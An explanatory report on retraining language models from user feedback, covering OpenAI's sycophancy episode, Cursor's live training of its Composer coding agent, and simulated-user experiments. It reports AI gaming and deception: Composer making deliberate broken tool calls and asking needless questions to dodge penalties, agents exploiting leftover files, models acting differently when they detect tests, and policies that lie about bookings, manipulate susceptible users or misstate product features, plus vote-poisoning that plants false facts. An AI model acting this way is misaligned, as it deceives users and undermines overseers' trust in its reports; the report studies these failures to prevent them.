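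OpenAI extended its tests in October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that replies that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations became 65–80% less common. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* described two independent studies suggesting that OpenAI's models have improved. One found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the other found a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

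Many users missed the old behaviour, however. Some described GPT-5 as cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash. It retired the model on 13 February 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave declining traffic as the reason, although officials had said internally that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT users. The allegations do not establish that ChatGPT caused those harms.

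Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal is in tension with the promise to value long-term satisfaction, because the withdrawn update had also done well on daily return visits.

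On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and other matters, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

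## Cursor's coding agent: a new checkpoint every five hours

OpenAI needed about five days to release its flattering GPT-4o update, recognise the fault and restore an older version. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, can replace its coding model several times a day. The model, Composer, is an agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code until it has finished a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Composer's retraining loop. SpaceX bought the company in August and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

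### Tab and the decision to stay silent

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model. A completion model has to decide whether to suggest anything at all, because a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, cites a 2022 analysis of how GitHub's Copilot handled this. Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor built the decision into Tab's reward instead. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

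0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

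### The Composer loop

Composer's loop has the same structure but a longer cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and collects billions of tokens of user interactions.
2. It turns users' responses into rewards, which depend partly on the agent's edits.
3. It adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions.
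5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

Jackson and colleagues describe training the policy directly on user signals and mention no separate preference model. A language model may still interpret some of those signals, since the system has to recognise when a message expresses dissatisfaction. ZenML's *Engineering and Optimizing an Agent Harness for Production AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that Cursor uses a language model to judge user satisfaction, though as a measure of quality rather than as a training reward.

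Cursor doesn't use a preference model, so it has no labelling bill and no learned scores that go out of date, as Meta's did within a month. The policy also can't exploit a preference model's errors. But Cursor has no scoring model to check against human choices before training, and it can only get a reward by giving the agent's work to a real person, even when the work is bad.

Each person also responds to only one attempt. In simulation, a developer can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, according to *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the people behind Composer 2. Suppose the agent succeeds at an easy task nine times out of ten, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success then scores 0.1 above the group's average and a failure 0.9 below it, so each failure affects training more than each success. With a single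 live attempt, Cursor may have to compare the result with the average over other tasks. If that average is 0.5, the same success scores 0.5 above it, mostly because the task was easy. This noise helps explain why Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the Tab loop, which ran into the same problem. GRPO, the algorithm that Meta used for its characters, needs a group of replies to each prompt, so RLinf's team switched to a method that needs only one. They accepted noisier training and limited the size of each update. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and scored higher than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the team had too few real users, so they used a language model to simulate users and score the results.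 The experiment therefore shows that the software works, but doesn't establish whether programmers would prefer the completions.

### Simulation comes first

Live training can't create a good agent from scratch. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that people would stop using a bad model and then give no feedback. Cursor therefore first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulation.

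The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage. Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on code. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the product. The main reward is for correctness, brevity and sound engineering. Smaller rewards cover style and communication, with penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The model's score on CursorBench rose from 36.0% to 61.3%.

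Cursor also trains on live traffic mainly because simulation reproduces the computer much better than the person using it. The simulated computer must still closely match a real one because, as Cassano explained, a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and behave differently there than in production.

### What speed protects against

Tab's training relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem. It gives the direction in which to change the weights as

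average of [∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the policy's action, π is the probability the policy gives that action, and R is the reward. The average must be over actions the current policy takes. After an update, the logged actions come from the previous policy, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Cursor therefore releases the new version and collects new data. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Composer's five-hour cycle keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy.

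Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops improving the objective. Suppose an agent asks a clarifying question on 5% of tasks and would earn the most reward at 10%. The logged data correctly show that asking more often would earn more reward, and each update adds three percentage points. After two updates the rate is 11%, and new data would show that asking more often no longer helps. A team that made five updates from the original data would reach 20%.

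New data corrects the overshoot in this example because the reward falls once the agent asks too much. If the reward is wrong and keeps rising while the work gets worse, training on new data will reinforce the mistake, and frequent updates will compound it sooner. Frequent updates reduce reliance on stale data, but they don't prevent reward hacking. Cursor has not published a comparison of five-hour updates with daily or weekly ones, so it is unknown how much the fresher data helps.

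Keeping the data on-policy also wastes processor time. Cassano said that processors sit idle for long periods in the live loop because training has to wait for users. In simulation, Cursor accepts slightly outdated data to keep its processors busy.

### The A/B results

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
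| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals or sample sizes, and they don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If the changes are relative and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, the new share would be about 9.7%. Some of the drop could come from the shorter wait rather than from better code.

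The first measure, the share of edits that users keep, can also rise when the agent does less useful work. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, of which 70 are routine, with a 90% chance of being kept, and 30 are risky, with a 50% chance. Users keep 78 of the 100. If the agent stops attempting ten of the risky edits, users keep 73 of 90, or 81%. To rule this out, Cursor would need to report the number of edits alongside the share kept. Cursor's agent later learned this kind of avoidance in training.

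### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the agent makes a broken tool call instead, Cursor discards the example, so the agent gets 0, which is better than −0.6. On a task with a 90% chance of success, an honest attempt averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent has no reason to avoid making one.

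The policy can learn to make broken calls even though examples containing them never reach training. Each failed attempt with valid calls makes such attempts at hard tasks less likely, and the lost probability shifts to other actions, including broken calls. No training example makes the broken calls less likely. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but this can happen without the policy planning to cheat.

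Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. With a penalty of −1 for a broken call, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success is the better choice, because its expected reward is −0.6. With a penalty of only −0.5, breaking the call would still earn a higher expected reward on any task with less than a 25% chance of success.

Discarding data can create the same incentive in simulated training. Some developers drop attempts that exceed the maximum length, so an agent heading for failure can escape the penalty by continuing until it exceeds the limit. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites mixed results from this practice, including one team whose model's outputs grew too long too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from dropping overlong attempts in small trials and kept them.

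The other failure was that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. If a kept edit scores 1 and a rejected one −1, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected score of −0.2, while a question scores 0. Tab's reward works the same way, which is useful because nobody has asked Tab for a suggestion, but a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug wants an edit.

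This simple reward would make the agent ask only when an edit had less than an even chance of success. Composer asked more often than that, and its editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that kept the incentive to avoid edits from ever reversing, but they don't explain the quirk. One possibility is that training compared each edit with the average edit and gave questions a neutral score. Suppose four types of edit have chances of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, which makes them worth 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The average is 0.2, so the agent learns to ask questions instead of making the last two types. Dropping those raises the average to 0.6, so the 70% type now falls below the average too.

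Cursor noticed the falling rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, but did not publish the new formula. A small penalty for each question would be one way to do this. With a penalty of 0.3, attempting the edit with a 40% chance of being good (−0.2) is better than asking a question that leads nowhere (−0.3). If the user's answer would raise that chance to 90%, asking first is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so useful questions are still rewarded, provided the reward also counts the edit that follows the answer. Cursor's test suite for Composer 2 checks the balance between asking and editing, with one test for ambiguous requests and another for editing code when the user only asked a question.

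### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. They say that a model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, but that in live training each attempted hack becomes a bug report, because real users are trying to get work done.

This is plausible for faults that users notice. If an agent deletes a function to make an error disappear, the user will often reverse the edit within minutes. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in a reward hack it doesn't. Neither of Cursor's examples shows users alerting Cursor to the problem. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through its monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken calls.

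Monitoring can catch an agent's tricks in simulation as well as in live use, provided it measures the right thing. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (Cursor, May 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. The agent once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and once decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside interface. AI monitoring tools helped Cursor find and diagnose both tricks.

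Security flaws are much harder for users to notice. Suppose an agent can write a database query in an unsafe way that lets an attacker read private records, or in a safe way that needs a few more lines. Both pass the programmer's tests. If programmers keep 90% of the unsafe edits and 88% of the safe ones, because the extra lines annoy a few people, the average rewards are 0.80 and 0.76, so training favours the unsafe version. The flaw would also count as a success on a measure of how much code stays in place, until someone found it. If that took six months, a loop running at full speed would have released about 870 more checkpoints by then.

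A penalty that arrives that late applies to a policy Cursor has long since replaced. Cursor could make better use of the discovery by adding a test that every checkpoint must pass before release. An automatic security scan could lower the reward at once for known types of flaw. For the rest, Cursor would need security reviewers to examine a random sample of kept edits, including ones nobody complained about.

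Frequent releases also make a slow decline harder to detect. Suppose the regression tests can detect a drop of two points, but quality falls by only 0.1 point per checkpoint. Every checkpoint passes when compared with the one before, but after a week of five-hour updates the agent is more than three points worse. Meta's alarm for suspiciously high win rates would not help, because each change is so small. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed version from a month earlier would reveal the decline, if the tests measure the quality that is falling.

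### When the feedback comes hours later

Most Composer sessions are short, and users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user every few hours or less often. An eight-hour task would outlast the five-hour checkpoint that started it, so its result would be off-policy. If Cursor trained only on tasks that finished within the cycle, it would learn mostly from short ones, and discarded data would again shape the policy. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle again.

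Longer tasks also produce fewer rewards. A programmer who now responds to eight edits a day might respond to two finished tasks instead, so the loop would take four times as long to collect the same number of responses. This would be especially limiting for Cursor's idea of adapting Composer to individual organisations, since one company's programmers produce far less data than all users together.

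A single verdict on a long task also gives little information about which step was at fault. Suppose one bad tool call lowers the chance of success from 80% to 79%. By a standard rule of thumb, a developer would need about 25,000 tasks with the bad call, and as many without it, to detect the difference reliably. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more targeted method, similar to OpenClaw-RL's hints. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools, and training adjusts the policy's probabilities for that turn only. The method suits errors that are easy to locate, such as a wrong tool name, but helps less when a poor design decision in the first hour causes trouble in the sixth, because someone must first find the mistake.

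Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer feedback to be clearer because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should be true of feedback on whether a feature works. But the median CursorBench task already changes 181 lines of code, and a programmer who receives several hours of an agent's work may check that the feature runs and accept the code without reading it.

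## Simulated deployments: misleading users and months of nightly updates

When a programmer accepts hours of an agent's work without reading it, the developer gets a rating but can't tell whether the work was any good. In a simulation, a language model plays the user, and researchers can record both its reaction to each reply and whether the agent really did the task, such as booking a flight. They can also repeat the cycle of feedback and retraining many times without putting anyone at risk. However, simulated users may not react as people do.

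### Four settings with simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, is an early experiment of this kind. It has four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, the user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drinking.
- In booking chats, the user wants a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returns an error, which only the chatbot sees.
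- In advice chats, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides.
- In political chats, the user asks a question that reveals an opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then updated the policy and collected new conversations with it.

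A thumb applies to a single reply, so there is no preference pair to train on. The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which calculates a loss for each reply separately:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the same log-ratio of policy to reference probability as in direct preference optimisation. The average of r over the policy's own replies to that prompt is z, which stands in for the missing second reply. Training lowers the loss by raising r relative to z for liked replies and lowering it relative to z for disliked ones.

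Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the policy encouraged the habits users were struggling with. In booking chats, it told users the booking had gone through, acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or questioned whether they should travel. In advice chats it left out the risks, and in political chats it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

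Some of these results follow from how the researchers built the simulation. Real booking tools, for example, usually work. In the advice chats, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence of what a policy learns when users reward such replies, but it can't show how often real users would reward them.

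### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who ask for help with a gambling problem probably don't want encouragement to gamble. The researchers therefore divided the therapy-style users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group who didn't. Each conversation began with background notes on the user, similar to the memories some chatbots keep. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The notes described the susceptible users as easily influenced, but the result also held without that description.

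Targeting a small group pays because it costs nothing with the other users. Here is an invented example with ratings out of 10.

| Policy | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with susceptible users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The policy that targets susceptible users gets the highest average, but only by 0.1, so it would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

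The selection rule may have made the targeting easier to learn. Only 6.25% of conversations count as thumbs-up. If these include every conversation with a happy susceptible user, 2% of users supply 32% of the positive examples. Something similar could happen with live thumbs. Most people never give one, so a few enthusiastic users can supply much of the data.

Policies trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, so the tests often missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. The researchers also had a trained policy write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer searching the reasoning for bad intentions might have found little to worry about. Such reasoning may not reflect how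 a model arrives at its reply, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data, including Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, to every round of training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, the therapy-style policy stayed nearly as harmful. But it did better on the public tests, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the problem.

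They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm. These filters often helped, but none was best in every setting. In the booking chats, a filter stopped the policy from learning to lie about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter didn't catch. In the therapy-style and political chats, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful examples, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

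Another version counted the removed conversations as thumbs-down. Cursor solved its problem with broken tool calls in a similar way, but here the change brought no clear advantage. This may be because software can detect every broken tool call, while a filter can penalise only the manipulation it detects.

Later work with real users makes the central assumption more believable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched user feedback from Anthropic's Claude.ai for conversations that could disempower people in ways they would regret. These were a small share, but they received thumbs-up more often than average. On artificial prompts, even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The paper doesn't show that training on these ratings made Claude worse, and it acknowledges that some people may want to defer to an AI.

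Simulated users also have a role outside safety research. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies misalignment in models that compete for audiences, cites growing support for using simulated users to improve language models. A policy could exploit weaknesses in simulated users too, and no real customers would be there to report the problem.

### When a few users try to mislead everyone

Some users give misleading votes on purpose. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user's votes can change what a retrained model tells everyone. In their experiments, such votes planted false facts in the model and made it more likely to write insecure code, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

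Adding honest votes had little effect in these experiments, probably because they concerned unrelated subjects and did not contradict the false claim. Developers have often assumed that thousands of honest votes would outweigh a few dishonest ones. The researchers tested one 7-billion-parameter model and only a few false claims, and companies may already have filters that would stop such an attack.

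Hilel and colleagues only outline defences: auditing feedback, cleaning it before training, developing methods that are harder to mislead, and being cautious with unfiltered votes. Developers could start with the BlenderBot filter that judged each user's whole record. They could also limit how many votes each account contributes, though someone with many accounts could evade the limit.

### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

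Honest users can mislead a model just as badly if they can't see what happened. The users in the booking chats didn't know that the tool had failed, so they rewarded the chatbot for saying it had worked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with a shopping adviser and tested a possible solution.

The adviser helps a customer choose between three products. It can see their full specifications and the customer can't. The researchers score the result as follows:

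- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks a feature the customer needs
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 would score 0.8.

When a simulated customer rated the adviser straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but pushed the average score for real benefit below zero. The adviser learned, for example, to say that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't. In the alternative method, the customer decided what to buy and saw a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Training with these later ratings raised both satisfaction and real benefit.

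The simulator can be imperfect as long as the adviser's claims can't change the outcome it shows. A false claim can persuade a customer to buy a television without changing whether the simulated television meets the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two advisers on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their product met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

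| When customers gave the training ratings | Rating before seeing the outcome | Rating after seeing it | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An A/B test that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference between the two advisers. Simulating what happens after the chat is practical when a product specification determines whether the advice was good. It would be much harder to simulate what happens to someone who takes a chatbot's advice about changing careers, or to software that a company maintains for years.

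### A year of nightly updates

Most of these experiments stop after a few rounds. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small agents for up to a year, updating them every night. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and all 127 of its runs used simulated users.

Most of the runs use WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent receives a request, searches the shop and tries to buy a matching product within 15 steps. The benchmark scores the purchase from 0 to 1, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. The agent is a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

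The agent attempts 30 tasks a day. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to learn from, and each night the agent trains on those and on recent earlier ones. The judge fills the role of the preference model in other loops, but it mostly accepts or rejects single attempts instead of comparing two. Regular exams on 50 unseen tasks, scored out of 100, measure the agent's progress.

Kongsilp compared five judges. The scores below are averages on day 14. An agent that never trained scored 14.

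| Judge | What the judge goes by | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the user gave, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The agent's own reflection on its attempt | 27 |
| Self, with the user's words | The same reflection, plus what the user said | 23 |
| Feedback reader | A separate, frozen model that reads the user's request and reaction but never sees the agent's work | 40 |

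No deployed system could use the true-outcome judge, which serves as an upper bound. The stated-verdict judge is also idealized, because real developers have to interpret what users write. The feedback reader's score comes from a follow-up experiment with the same simulated user, in which the true-outcome judge scored 62.

Agents that judged themselves learned quickly at first. Without the user's words, they averaged 55 on day 7, not far below the upper bound. But all nine self-judged runs that completed two weeks scored lower on day 14 than on day 7.

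Kongsilp let five runs that also received the user's words continue for a year to see whether they would recover. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Three of the five finished at zero, while a single run with the true-outcome judge finished at 61. Scores also fell in the second week with all four adapter designs tested, including two that froze older learning.

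The failed attempts that self-judging agents accepted are a likely cause of the gap. Part of it could also come from retries. With every judge except the true-outcome one, the agent got a second try after a rejected attempt, and successful retries became extra training data. A larger model might also be a better judge of its own work.

The exam scores also measure a narrow skill. Before training, the agent bought something on only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks with the true-outcome judge, it bought something on 99%, but the average quality of its purchases hardly changed. It had mainly learned to complete a purchase, and in the runs that collapsed, it stopped completing them. Such a simple skill may be quicker to learn and lose than giving good advice.

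### When the judge mistakes politeness for success

The feedback reader is another small Qwen3 model. Kongsilp trained it on public conversations, including data from WildReward and WildFeedback, then froze it so that the agent's training couldn't change how it classified reactions. It sorts each reaction into one of five classes: exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear. An attempt becomes a lesson only if the reaction falls into one of the first two classes.

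The first version of the reader worked with a user who reacted plainly, for example by saying that a purchase was perfect or the wrong kind. It accepted at most seven lessons per run over two weeks. Four of the five runs still reached scores between 34 and 59, without falling back as the self-judged runs had.

Kongsilp then made the simulated users more lifelike. Some now complained politely, gave vague answers, or thanked the agent and left. One shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and said goodbye. The second version of the reader gave this conversation the top score, with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a training example.

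Three of the five runs learned from one to three such goodbyes on the first night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57, close to the upper bound of 62.

A single bad lesson could do so much damage because the readers accepted at most six attempts on the first night. Each step was also a separate training example, so a failed attempt of 15 steps had five times the weight of a three-step purchase. Once an agent stops buying, all its attempts fail, and any that the reader accepts reinforce the habit. When Kongsilp gave each attempt equal weight and trained only after five new lessons, two of five runs still collapsed.

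The third version of the reader first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict on the result, and only then identifies the verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

Suppose 13 of the agent's 30 attempts on the first day end with a give-up or a polite complaint. At those error rates, the second version would accept about two of them. The third would accept 0.13 on average, so roughly one run in eight would train on a bad example the first night. In the actual experiment, one of the five runs trained on a single give-up that night, fell to zero and stayed there.

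The other four runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, near the upper bound of 63. This is encouraging, but Kongsilp had written the simulated user and then built the third version to correct the second one's mistakes. The third version's labelling guide included a goodbye almost identical to the loafers shopper's. This version might work less well on kinds of politeness that Kongsilp hadn't seen.

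Those four runs also declined, falling to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, when they were no better than self-judging. Bad lessons probably don't explain the whole decline, because at most 10% of what the runs learned from had failed. The stricter reader accepted only about two lessons a day, while the true-outcome judge accepted about 20.

Kongsilp does not settle what causes the decline. The agent may have learned a few old purchases too closely and become worse at everything else, because each night's training reuses the latest 40 to 50 lessons. At two new lessons a day, the agent keeps training on the same purchase for about three weeks, whereas at 20 a day a lesson drops out after two or three days. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether a shortage of lessons alone causes the decline.

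### Customers who thank the agent for a failure

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where success depends on the final state of a company database. The customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, saw only the conversation, not the database. Agents with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three runs for each size and judge.

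Of the conversations that the reader accepted as training examples, 80% were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect and thanked the agent. The reader correctly classified this customer as satisfied. A more accurate reader couldn't have helped, because the customer didn't know the task had failed.

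The larger agent became much worse. The figures below are the percentages of exam tasks it completed, averaged over three runs. It never practised telecom tasks.

| Judge | Airline, day 0 | Airline, day 30 | Retail, day 0 | Retail, day 30 | Telecom, day 0 | Telecom, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% | 35% | 11% | 6% | 32% | 10% |
| Feedback reader | 25% | 2% | 11% | 3% | 33% | 8% |

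Across all the exam tasks, the larger agent's success rate fell from 23% to 4% with the feedback reader, while the smaller agent's fell only from 21% to 15%. With three runs per judge, only the airline result shows a clear difference between the two judges for the larger agent.

Even with the true-outcome judge, the larger agent's overall success fell from 23% to 13%. The judge's labels were all correct, but nearly three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, because the agent succeeded most often at those. Choosing only successes therefore gave the agent more practice at what it could already do. Balancing the lessons across task types might prevent this, but Kongsilp didn't test it.

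Kongsilp suggests learning from what customers do as well as what they say. A customer may thank an agent for the wrong shoes but will probably still return them. A return or cancellation can also reveal a failure that nobody could see during the conversation, though the signal may come weeks later.

### How well bad lessons predict the result

Across 97 WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons generally scored lower on the day 14 exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every run with a larger share of failures had a lower score.

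This correlation overstates how much the bad lessons explain. A collapsed agent can produce only failures, so a low score also increases the share of bad lessons. The true-outcome runs also strengthen the correlation because they all had high scores and no failures among their lessons, and without them it is −0.61. Among the self-judged runs alone, the relationship is weak, so bad lessons don't fully explain why self-judging failed.

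The first night gives better evidence, since all the agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a feedback reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of them ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson. The runs also differed in their readers, users and training settings, so adding one lesson from a failed attempt to randomly chosen runs would be a more direct test.

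### Keeping feedback in memory instead

An agent can also use feedback without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents an external memory. After each task, the agent writes down a short rule, such as "when a customer reports a stolen card, freeze it before ordering a replacement" (an invented example). It can then search for useful rules in later tasks.

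They tested this on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept no memory between attempts. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded 1.6 times as often as the baseline when it learned only whether each attempt had worked. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. With the same corrections, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%.

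These results don't show that memory is better than nightly training. The agents repeated the same tasks, so they could benefit from remembering a particular solution, whereas Kongsilp's exams used unseen tasks. The feedback they received was also always right, because it came from the benchmark rather than a polite customer. The three researchers work for The Memory Company and were testing its memory system.

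Memory has practical advantages. A developer can read a bad rule and delete it, while removing a bad lesson from the weights may require going back to an older version of the model. Rules can also move between models. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude's rose by about 7 points with Mistral's rules. Tablan and colleagues also limited what an agent could record when it knew only that an attempt had failed. It could write down what to avoid but couldn't claim to know the right answer.

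But a wrong rule can still spread through memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service agent that began to offer refunds nobody had requested, because its memory linked refunds with high ratings. The paper finds that specific incidents in an agent's experience can be enough to cause such problems. Memory can also change an agent's behaviour immediately, without the tests a developer would normally run on a retrained model. A company could have someone check new rules before the agent uses them, at least for actions that cost money, but it would then be paying for human review again.

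## Why repeated rounds drift: formal models of the loop

Kongsilp's shopping agents got worse partly because they learned from failures that a judge had mistaken for successes. But a small calculation shows that a loop can end up far from where it started even when every user judges honestly and nobody misreads those judgments.

### A slight preference over thirty rounds

Suppose a chatbot writes either in a chatty style, A, or in a plain style, B, and A makes up a share p of its replies. In each round, users see two replies drawn at random from the policy and pick one, and the next policy copies the picked replies exactly. With probability p², both replies are in style A, so the user has to pick A. With probability 2p(1 − p) the pair is mixed, and users then pick A a fraction s of the time. The next share of A is

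p² + 2p(1 − p)s = p + p(1 − p)(2s − 1)

If A starts at 50% and wins 55% of mixed pairs, its share rises to 52.5% after one round, a change few people would notice. It passes 95% in round 29. The table compares this with two safeguards. In one, a tenth of each round's data comes from a fixed source in which A's share is 50%. In the other, the developer trains each new policy on the original data and every later batch, all of equal size.

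| Rounds | Picked replies only | 10% from a fixed source | All earlier data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 64% | 55% |
| 20 | 89% | 68% | 57% |
| 30 | 96% | 69% | 58% |

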